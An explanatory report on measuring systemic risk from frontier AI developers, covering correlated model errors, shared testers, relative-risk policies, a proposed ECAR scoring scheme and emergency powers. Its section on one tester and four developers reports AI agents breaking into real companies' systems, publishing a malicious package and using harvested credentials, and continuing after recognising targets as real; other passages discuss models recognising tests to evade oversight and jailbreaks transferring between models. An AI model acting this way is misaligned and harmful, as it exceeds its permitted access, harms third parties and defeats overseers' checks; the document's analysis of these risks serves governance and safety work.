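Large banks have to report the figures behind their Basel scores, but AI developers mostly choose what to reveal, and they have been revealing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford and other universities, fell by 18 points out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Developers were most secretive about their training data, their compute, and how people used their models. An analyst needs the compute and usage data to estimate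 a developer's size.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition used new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the change in the average can overstate or understate how much any one company changed. Comparing the same companies on the same questions would give a better measure.

The Safety Index has the same shortage of evidence. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey, and all four finished in the bottom half. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor safety practice.

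How analysts treat missing scores can decide a ranking. Suppose Developer A scores 80 out of 100 on four indicators and withholds the fifth, while Developer B scores 70 on all five. If the analyst ignores the gap, A ranks higher, by 80 to 70. If the analyst counts it as zero, A's average falls to 64 and B ranks higher. Ignoring gaps rewards developers for hiding their worst results, but counting them as zero assumes that every withheld result is the worst possible. It would be more honest to publish A's possible range, from 64 to 84, and leave the two developers unranked until A reports the missing score. A regulator that had to act before then could use the bottom of the range, which would give A a reason to disclose.

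California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of AI, the area that public benchmarks cover worst. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. If the state asked every developer for the same figures in the same form, officials could compare companies' internal use of AI without publishing commercial secrets.

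## Measuring failures that developers share

Adding up developers' individual risk scores can give a misleading estimate of total risk, because developers rely on some of the same suppliers, build models with similar flaws and react to what their rivals release.

### Five developers and one common cause

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of a serious failure every year. If their failures are independent,

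P(at least one fails) = 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

P(two or more fail) = 1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 0.38%

Now suppose that half of each developer's risk comes from a single cause that strikes all five at once, such as a flaw in software they all use. The common cause has a 1% chance of occurring, and each developer has a further 1% chance of failing for its own reasons. Then

P(at least one fails) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99⁵ = 5.9%

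P(two or more fail) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00098 = 1.1%

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of the shared part.

| Part of each developer's risk that is shared | At least one fails | Two or more fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.38% | 3 in a billion |
| 10% | 8.9% | 0.51% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 1.1% | 1% |
| All | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The five scores add up to 10% in every row. That total roughly gives the average number of failures, about one every ten years, but it doesn't show whether several developers tend to fail in the same year. For the same total, shared causes make years with a failure rarer, but those years more often involve several developers.

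The bottom row is the safest if one failure is enough to start a pandemic, but the top row is safest if the danger comes from several failures at once, for instance because they overwhelm the people responding. In this example, sharing raises the expected damage if a failure of all five does more than five times the damage of a single failure.

An analyst couldn't learn which row is correct by waiting, because with half the risk shared, the common cause would occur about once a century. The alternative is to find and measure the things that could make developers fail together.

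### Similar errors across models

Researchers have the most data on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of four-option questions, pairs of the 71 models tested agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

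Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but accurate models tended to share errors even when their companies and architectures differed. This matters for frontier developers, whose models are the most accurate.

Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

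κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The full version of κ also accounts for how much probability each model gives to every option.

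Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that κ, their measure of similarity, rose with accuracy. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain much of this trend. Good models might fail only on the hardest questions, where all models make the same mistake, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

Shared errors weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama 67%, although Llama was more accurate. A developer that uses a rival's model as a monitor may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

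Results from 2026 vary widely. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, but at only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their combined verdict is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. The study's six frontier judges had an average correlation of 0.44, so their combined verdict was worth about 1.9 independent opinions.

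*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 in the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, even though an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of just 0.12 over 62 tasks between Claude and Gemini, the two best models in the study, so accurate models don't always share their errors.

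These studies make it unreasonable to assume that models fail independently just because different companies built them. But none of the figures can be used as the shared part of the risk in the five-developer example, because answering an exam question wrongly is very different from losing control of an agent.

### Why pairs of models are not enough

Even a correct correlation for every pair of developers wouldn't show how often all of them fail together. In this invented case, three developers face four equally likely kinds of year:

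| Kind of year | Who fails in world 1 | Who fails in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | Nobody | C |

In both worlds, each developer fails in half of all years and each pair fails together in a quarter of them, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But all three developers fail together in one year out of four in world 2, and never in world 1.

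*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and tests it on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while estimates from the pairwise correlations were 2.1 to 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model. Still, the result suggests that analysts should count joint failures directly, which requires developers or testers to publish results for each question instead of one average score.

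### Weaknesses that work on several models

For misuse, the important shared failure is vulnerability to the same attacks. If a prompt that gets around one company's safeguards also works on its rivals' models, someone who finds it can misuse all of them, and the companies may all have to repair their models at the same time.

Separate break rates don't show how often the same attack works on more than one model. Suppose that 3% of attacks succeed against one model and 6% against another. If the two models' weaknesses are unrelated, 0.18% of attacks will succeed against both. If every attack that breaks the first model also breaks the second, 3% will, which is about 17 times as many. A tester that tries the same attacks on several models could publish this overlap without revealing the attacks.

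### Shared cloud, tools and data

Financial regulators worry about similar dependence among the users of AI. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) is a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system. It ranks the ways AI could make a financial crisis more likely, putting the difficulty of monitoring AI first. Next come the small number of AI providers, any of which could become a single point of failure, and the widespread use of similar models, which could lead firms to make the same bad decisions at once.

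Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model the second and third of these dangers mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. A bank can normally reduce its risk by spreading its loans over many borrowers. But if many AI agents run on one model, a fault in that model can affect them all, so adding more agents never reduces the risk below a floor. In the five-developer example with half the risk shared, that floor is 1%, so a hundred developers exposed to the same cause would still have a 1% chance of all failing together.

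Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, conclude that monitoring can't lower this floor and that only limiting the dependence beforehand can. This conclusion depends partly on their assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action in time, and their numbers are only illustrative. Where a person has time to step in, monitoring could help more than their model implies.

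An analyst could start by listing which AI developers depend on each cloud provider, software library and data source, what they use it for, and how long they would take to switch. Two cloud companies may run the same vulnerable software, so counting suppliers isn't enough. Data sources are the hardest to check, because developers are secretive about what they train on.

A shared tool can spread a failure quickly. During a test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not set out to attack, and Claude used credentials it collected there to get further into the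 company's systems.

### One tester, four developers

That test took place in an environment built by Irregular, an Israeli firm that several frontier developers pay to test their models' hacking skills before release. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations' systems from Irregular's environments in 2026. The public learned of this one company at a time, over seven weeks:

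- **Anthropic** disclosed three incidents on 30 July, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Six of the runs had reached real targets.
- **OpenAI** reported in early August that a model had broken into a website after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. This was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had found their own way out.
- **Meta** confirmed its incident to the BBC days later and blamed a misconfiguration, as Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system* reports.
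- **Google** admitted in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google hadn't thought the incidents needed public disclosure, because they did the companies no harm.

The first explanation is the test setup. In one scenario, the model had to break into a fictional company, but the name Irregular had invented for it matched a real internet domain. Irregular had left internet access on, while Anthropic's prompt told Claude it had none. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. Google's model also attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one.

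Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes all the disclosures as one underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. Anthropic's account, however, describes its three incidents as occurring in three different scenarios that shared an open internet connection.

The incidents would count as four failures by developer but one by cause. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that they are mainly evidence about how companies manage their suppliers, because they share one faulty test environment. If four companies had independently lost control of their models, that would be evidence about how capable the models were.

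The open connection caused these incidents, but it doesn't entirely excuse the models, which behaved differently once they had reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in all four of its runs and continued each time. A newer, internal Anthropic model stopped when it identified the target as real, and Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases. An analyst could count the open connection once, as a shared failure, and count each model's response as evidence about its developer. The responses are weak grounds for ranking the companies, because there are so few cases and the tasks differed in each.

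The faulty environments gave the models an opportunity to misbehave, but better environments wouldn't remove the danger, because models have misbehaved in other settings too. Digital Trends reports that in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions online 19 times in 122 runs.

The flaw was hard to notice because it rarely had any effect. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It typically runs thousands of simulations before a release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer that ran 10,000 simulations would have a 63% chance of at least one incident. A flaw this rare can therefore easily affect every developer that uses the same environment.

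A shared tester can also miss a dangerous skill, and every client may then release a model in the false belief that it is safe. But identical tests make developers easier to compare, and a tester that discovers a flaw can warn all its clients at once, as Irregular did in late July.

To measure this kind of dependence, an analyst would need to know which developers use each tester, for which tests, whether anyone else checks that the tests are sealed off, and how many incidents there have been. A tester with many clients is best placed to count incidents, but it owes those clients confidentiality and has its own reputation to protect. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular didn't state the total number of incidents.

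### Judging risk against rivals

Developers can also raise one another's risk by competing, even when they share no fault. Some of their safety policies openly allow for this. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies considered a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models rivals had already released. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though some only implied that they did this.

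As of October 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because this would then add little risk. Anthropic promised that, if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy was stricter, requiring the company to rigorously confirm the rival's position, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic has since revised its policy.

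There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere, a safeguard may inconvenience legitimate users without making anyone safer. A careful company that keeps the safeguard may also lose customers to a careless one. Developers can at least compare a new model's risk with an existing model's, whereas absolute risk is very hard to estimate. The argument is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight, since nobody can withdraw it.

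The argument depends on how far the models' weaknesses overlap. Suppose a rival's safeguards fail against 40% of attackers, and you relax yours so that they fail against 39% instead of 5%, which is still slightly better than the rival's. If everyone who can break your model can also break the rival's, the share of attackers who succeed with at least one model stays at 40%. If the weaknesses are unrelated, it rises from 43% to 63%.

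Williams and colleagues add the conditions that attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together. The argument is weaker still for accidents and loss of control, because a second model that might escape its developer's control adds a second chance of escape, whatever the first one does.

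A company would also have to judge its rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't establish whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of the company's thresholds, and a competitor's unpublished precautions are harder to assess.

Even accurate comparisons with rivals can let the total risk rise. If one of the five developers with independent 2% risks relaxes its safeguards and its risk rises to 3%, the chance of at least one failure increases from 9.6% to 10.5%, which may look acceptable. If the other four then match it, the chance reaches 14.1%. The first company's assessment would have left out most of this increase because it assumed that rivals would stay as they were. The least careful developer can therefore set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it would lower its safeguards, but that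 limit still depends on the rival's safeguards.

The increase can also be gradual. Suppose each of the five companies accepts any change that raises the total risk by no more than 5%, and each makes one change per quarter that raises it by the full 5%. After a year, the 20 changes have multiplied the total risk by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. Every change followed the rule, because each company compared the new risk only with the level just before its change. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

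Meta's policy set its critical threshold at a model without which a catastrophe "would not occur". If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can say that the catastrophe could have happened without its own, so neither model crosses the threshold. For the same reason, some rules for dividing risk assign small shares to developers whose models could replace one another.

Comparing every change with a fixed date, such as the start of 2025, would make the drift visible. Ten successive 5% increases would then show up as a 63% rise. Outsiders would also need a record of each time a company relaxed a safeguard because of a rival, with the level of protection before and after. OpenAI's policy already commits it to announcing such changes, so its decisions should be the easiest to count.

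## A worked design that turns scores into requirements

A regulator who has scored each developer and found the weaknesses they share still has to decide what to require of them. Bank supervisors have fixed rules for this step, under which a bank's importance score and the credit-to-GDP gap help set the capital it must hold. Mehta's July 2026 proposal is the fullest attempt to write similar rules for frontier AI. The controls on a model would depend on how much damage it could do and how important its developer is, and they would tighten for all developers when the sector's total rose quickly.

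The rules would cover models that developers use internally for research, testing and production. Developers usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and most laws on AI products apply only from release. The break-ins of 2026 happened during internal tests.

A government coordinator would collect reports of dangerous skills, signs of lost control, security breaches and alignment failures. It would pass each report to a group of specialists with an agreed response plan. Mehta suggests that two American agencies could share the coordinator's work, but neither has the power to require reports, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

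### Three scores for each model

Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR, estimates how far the damage could spread if a model turned out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the sector so far. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model. ECAR is an amount of compute, scaled down for models that can do less on their own or affect fewer systems. Its name recalls value at risk, but it does not include a probability or a loss. Mehta likens it to a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are also rough estimates but have been useful to supervisors.

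Cumulative Red-Team Hours, or CRTH, measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = Σ (hours × independence × access)

Independence ranges from just above 0 to 1. The weight for access is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those with an enhanced version of the customer interface and 0.2 for those with only the ordinary version. A low total means that people know less about the model, not that the model is dangerous.

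The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its developer's policies and limits its use of tools when testers put it under pressure or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

### The example of Model X

Mehta works through an invented case, Model X, which an important developer uses as a research agent.

| Factor | Best estimate | Range | Reason |
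|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | none | The developer disclosed it |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 | Many tools and long tasks, but it can't deploy code by itself |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 | About 400 internal users, but production systems use its code |

The best estimates multiply to 3.15 × 10²⁵. This is below the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X would avoid the strictest rules. But Mehta uses the upper end of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the top tier. Developers that reveal little get wider ranges and therefore higher scores.

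The range for reach affects Model X's tier more than the range for autonomy does, although Mehta attributes the result to the developer's incomplete disclosure of the model's tools, which widens the autonomy range. Raising only autonomy to its upper bound gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is below the top-tier threshold, while raising only reach gives 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is above it. If the developer could show that reach was no higher than 0.19, Model X would leave the top tier even with autonomy at 0.85.

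The test hours shrink a great deal once the weights apply:

| Testers | Raw hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

Top-tier models need 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X falls well short, although the raw hours of the developer's own team would have been enough alone. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75, because it behaves less consistently on long tasks. Four controls follow:

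- The model may send data only to an approved list of network destinations.
- Its code may not enter the production pipeline until an independent auditor has checked that route.
- The developer may not give it more users or tools.
- Independent evaluators must test it before anyone reconsiders its tier, which also adds to its weighted hours.

All the thresholds in the example are illustrative, and the access weights are placeholders. Nobody has tested them, and Mehta's paper contains no experiments.

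### Important developers and sudden surges

Mehta proposes a tier for developers as well as scores for models. The tier, called the Systemically Important AI Institution, would cover companies whose failure would be serious for the whole sector because of their capability, compute or role in other companies' systems. Their requirements would grow with everything they run, much as the largest banks need extra capital. Mehta doesn't weight the three criteria, so the tier is still much vaguer than the bank score it imitates.

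The Capability Surge Index tracks the sector. Its main input is the recent rate of change in the total ECAR of frontier models at the important developers. If S is that total, the rate is

(S now − S at the start of the period) / S at the start of the period

The period would be weeks to a few quarters, to match the speed of AI progress. Two faster signals would supplement this rate: whether models cross danger thresholds that officials declared in advance, and how quickly scores rise on standard tests of AI agents. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide not to tighten the rules.

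Suppose the index jumps and the coordinator raises the minimum for top-tier models from 1,000 to 1,500 weighted test hours. A model with 1,200 hours would pass before the increase and fail after it, even though neither the model nor its tests had changed.

A sum of ECAR scores leaves out the causes that could make several developers fail together. Mehta therefore wants the coordinator to track shared suppliers, data, tools and evaluation suites, and to raise an alarm if, for example, the same kind of jailbreak works on two developers' models within one reporting period. A coordinator who tracked these might have noticed in advance how many developers relied on the testing firm behind several of the 2026 break-ins. But Mehta acknowledges that supervisors needed decades of reports from banks before they could measure such links, and AI has no comparable reports yet.

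The surge requirement would relax when progress slowed. This makes sense in banking, because the danger from a credit boom passes once borrowers have repaid or defaulted. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen can still do so after progress stalls. Mehta defends relaxing the requirement partly on political grounds, arguing that rules that visibly loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government. Relaxing it would add only modest danger if officials kept the controls that depend on each model's own scores.

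### When one factor is near zero

ECAR is a product, so one small factor can offset two large ones. If the developer ran Model X in a sealed test and scored its reach at 0.01, the model's skills would be the same, but its ECAR would be 2.1 × 10²⁴, less than a twentieth of the top-tier threshold.

This is a serious fault in a measure of loss of control, because the fear is that a model will reach systems nobody meant it to reach. OpenAI's agents were in a supposedly isolated test when they attacked Hugging Face, so an assessor who scored them the day before would probably have rated their reach very low. Theft causes a similar problem, because a thief could connect a stolen model to anything.

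Mehta replies by proposing a small minimum reach for every model above a certain capability, and rescoring a model whenever its reach changes. A small minimum would achieve little, because Model X, with autonomy at 0.70, needs a reach of about 0.24 to enter the top tier. A minimum of 0.05 would leave its ECAR at a fifth of that tier's threshold. Rescoring would also come too late if the model's reach changed because it escaped.

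The proposal also allows a model's controls to tighten immediately, whatever its ECAR, if the model crosses a danger threshold that officials declared in advance. This trigger would be a much better safeguard than the product against harms that a single contained model could cause by escaping.

### A scale that moves with the frontier

Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the leading systems of the day. Mehta considers this an advantage because the scale keeps up with the sector. But relative scores don't show growth that all developers share, which is the same fault Crockett found in comparing banks with their peers.

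Suppose an assessor measures autonomy by time horizon. One developer's model can do 7-hour tasks and the leader's can do 10-hour tasks, so the first model's autonomy score is 0.7. If both horizons grow eightfold in a year, to 56 and 80 hours, its score stays at 0.7. Total ECAR would still rise with effective compute, which isn't measured relative to the leader, but the gain in autonomy would add nothing to it.

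A rival's progress can lower a developer's score. If the leader's autonomy doubled while Model X stayed the same, the upper bound on Model X's autonomy would halve to 0.425 and its upper ECAR would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X would drop out of the top tier even though the sector had become more dangerous.

The surge index could still detect shared growth through its tests of AI agents. A more direct solution would be to fix the scale at a stated date, such as the start of 2026, and let later models score above 1. Officials would then have to revise the tier boundaries from time to time, but everyone could see the changes.

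### How developers could game the scores

Mehta discusses seven ways the scheme could fail and calls gaming the most structurally important. A developer could describe a model's tools narrowly to lower its autonomy score, or leave out indirect users when estimating its reach.

Test hours are easy to inflate. Model X needs another 412 weighted hours, and the developer could get them in several ways:

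| Source of extra hours | Value of one hour | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Own team, full access | 0.30 | 1,373 |
| National institute, current access | 0.40 | 1,030 |
| Contractors who can retrain the model | 0.49 | 841 |
| National institute, full access | 1.00 | 412 |

The weights give the developer a good reason to let the national institute examine the model fully. But a developer that prefers privacy could have its own staff repeat old attacks for 1,373 hours and reach the minimum without learning anything. Mehta would discount repeated work, so someone would have to judge which attacks are new.

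A deeper problem is that a high robustness score is weak evidence against the failure that would matter most, in which a model behaves well until oversight weakens and then turns on its developer. Mehta expects the score to help detect such a model, but the model would behave well in the tests too, and Mehta cites evidence that some models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A low score would still be a useful warning about more ordinary faults.

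Mehta's remedies come from banking, where firms had used favourable assumptions in their own risk models to reduce the capital they needed. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank that estimates its own risk-weighted assets must use a figure that is at least 72.5% of the one from a standard method. If the bank calculates $50 billion and the standard method gives $100 billion, it has to use $72.5 billion.

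For AI, officials would write tables so that any trained assessor would assign the same values for autonomy and reach. Developers would publish both their own ECAR and the standard one, and outside auditors could check the inputs, with penalties for serious misreporting. If the 72.5% rule applied unchanged, a developer that claimed a score of 2 × 10²⁵ but had a standard score of 8 × 10²⁵ would have to use 5.8 × 10²⁵ and would stay in the top tier.

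These remedies would limit false or generous scoring. They would do less to stop a developer from changing its system to fit a lower category in the table, for instance by splitting one agent into several with few tools each. Mehta's scheme at least doesn't reward a developer for skipping tests, because low test hours raise the requirements.

Government officials could also misuse the scheme by using safety reports to spy on companies' technology or to punish a company that had fallen out of favour. Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on how officials use the data, court review, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them.

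### Testing the design

A figure such as 6.4 × 10²⁵ can look more rigorous than it is, and Mehta takes the danger of false assurance seriously. Regulators have no account of an AI system's capability that they can audit like a bank's balance sheet. No market continually reprices a developer's risk, and no institution can repair the damage if the controls fail, the way a central bank can lend to a failing banking system.

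Mehta answers that the scheme borrows the function of bank rules but not their exact form, and that a pilot could prove its metrics wrong. In the planned exercises, teams would act out events such as an employee stealing an internal agent or capability jumping suddenly at several developers. Observers would time how long officials took to sort the reports and how long the intruder stayed undetected.

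These exercises would test how well people respond to warnings, but not whether models with a higher ECAR cause more harm. Only a comparison of scores with later incidents could show that.

### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

The 5 × 10²⁵ line doesn't correspond to any probability of harm. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, work in the opposite direction. They begin with a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk that a developer must not exceed, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They then choose two kinds of indicator:

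- A **key risk indicator** measures the hazard, for example a model's score on a set of hacking tasks.
- A **key control indicator** measures how well the safeguards work, for example the share of attacks they stop.

Each threshold for the hazard has a matching minimum for the safeguards. If the safeguards can't meet it, the developer has to stop development until they can.

The tolerance, the hazard and the safeguards are tied together, so fixing any two determines the third. In a simple version, risk is the danger without safeguards multiplied by the share of attacks that get through, which means that

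share of attacks the safeguards must stop = 1 − (tolerance / risk without safeguards)

Suppose the tolerance is 1% a year. If a model's hacking score implies a 10% risk without safeguards, the safeguards must stop 90% of attacks. If it implies a 50% risk, they must stop 98%. A developer whose best safeguards stop 95% of attacks is limited to models with a risk of 20% or less before safeguards. Campos and colleagues think safeguards will usually limit capability in this way, because few safeguards exist for the worst risks and developers can control capability more easily.

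The hard part is translating a hacking score into a 10% risk. The proposal is to ask experts which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. This ties the task to a real-world risk, which an ECAR line does not do, but the result is only as reliable as the experts' judgement. A developer can do most of this work before training ends, so it need not delay a release.

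Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation, where the US limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They define the tolerance as the total risk society will accept from AI, so someone still has to divide it among developers. If five developers were each at a 1% yearly limit and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 4.9%.

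### Charging each developer for its risk

Investors could also put a price on the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and the developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

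Each developer's coupon would have a base rate and a surcharge. The surcharge would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, which does not exist yet but would be an independent score of the developer's safety practices. Investors could demand a higher base rate from every developer if they became more worried about AI in general, so the coupon could reflect both the sector's risk and the developer's own.

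The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund in an average year. Because the risk is new and uncertain, they would want an extra return of four to six times that loss:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million.

A fund of $500 million would cover only a quarter of one percent of a $200 billion loss. The incentive is also weak. On a $100 million share of the fund, a 14% coupon costs only $4 million a year more than a 10% coupon, while AI Frontiers estimates that frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety and compliance. Investors also lose the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or ends civilisation, so the price can't separate the two risks. Even if the market grew to the hoped-for $3 billion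 to $5 billion, the bonds would suit moderate disasters better than the worst ones.

The choice of trigger also affects the incentive. Paying out after a court ruling would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but someone has to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on total industry losses avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but it makes careful developers help pay for losses caused by careless ones. The bonds might be most useful as a source of information, because if they didn't sell at a plausible price, that would suggest investors thought the risk was higher than the developers had assumed.

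### Emergency powers and speed limits

Lawmakers have mostly proposed powers to act when danger is close. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

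Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. No AI incident disclosed by early November 2026 had caused harm on that scale, so officials would have had to rely on a forecast alone.

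Neither bill's emergency power would help much if the whole sector advanced too fast for safety work but no single model yet posed an imminent danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed that problem on 30 November in an outline for legislation that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline also included mandatory safety thresholds and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

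A wait like this causes the largest proportional slowdown when research is fastest. If each generation of models took four months to build, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months. If AI cut the work to one month, the wait would stretch the cycle to about four. No developer could go through more than about four generations a year, and officials wouldn't need to measure how much AI was speeding up research, a measurement that Anthropic's own threshold for doubled progress depends on. However, the wait wouldn't limit how much each generation improves, and developers could argue about which models count as new. Some safety experts object that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

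### California's plan

California has proposed a broader set of powers. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which refers to AI agents that worked together to defeat security controls and to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. The state's Government Operations Agency then consulted four outside experts and published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November.

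The state would set minimum standards for developers under its recommendations, and independent evaluators would test models throughout training, development and use. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the evaluators would give regulators their findings without redactions. That would remove one of the main weaknesses of METR's work at Anthropic, at least for officials.

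The state could also order a developer to shut down a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

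The recommendation closest to Mehta's surge index is a power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists this power among the main changes. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state would limit how much computing power a company could devote to having AI do AI research. Developers would also have to disclose how much they use for this.

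Computing power is a good thing to limit because officials can set the cap before a dangerous model exists. But a fixed cap, like a fixed compute threshold, would become less strict as AI became more efficient. If research efficiency improved as fast as Epoch AI estimates training efficiency does, the state would have to cut the cap each year to a sixth of the previous year's level to hold the amount of research steady.

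Developers could also game a cap. When a person chooses an experiment and an AI agent writes the code, runs it and interprets the results, a developer could plausibly describe the compute as supporting human research. Officials would need a standard rule for such cases, like Mehta's tables, and auditors willing to enforce it.

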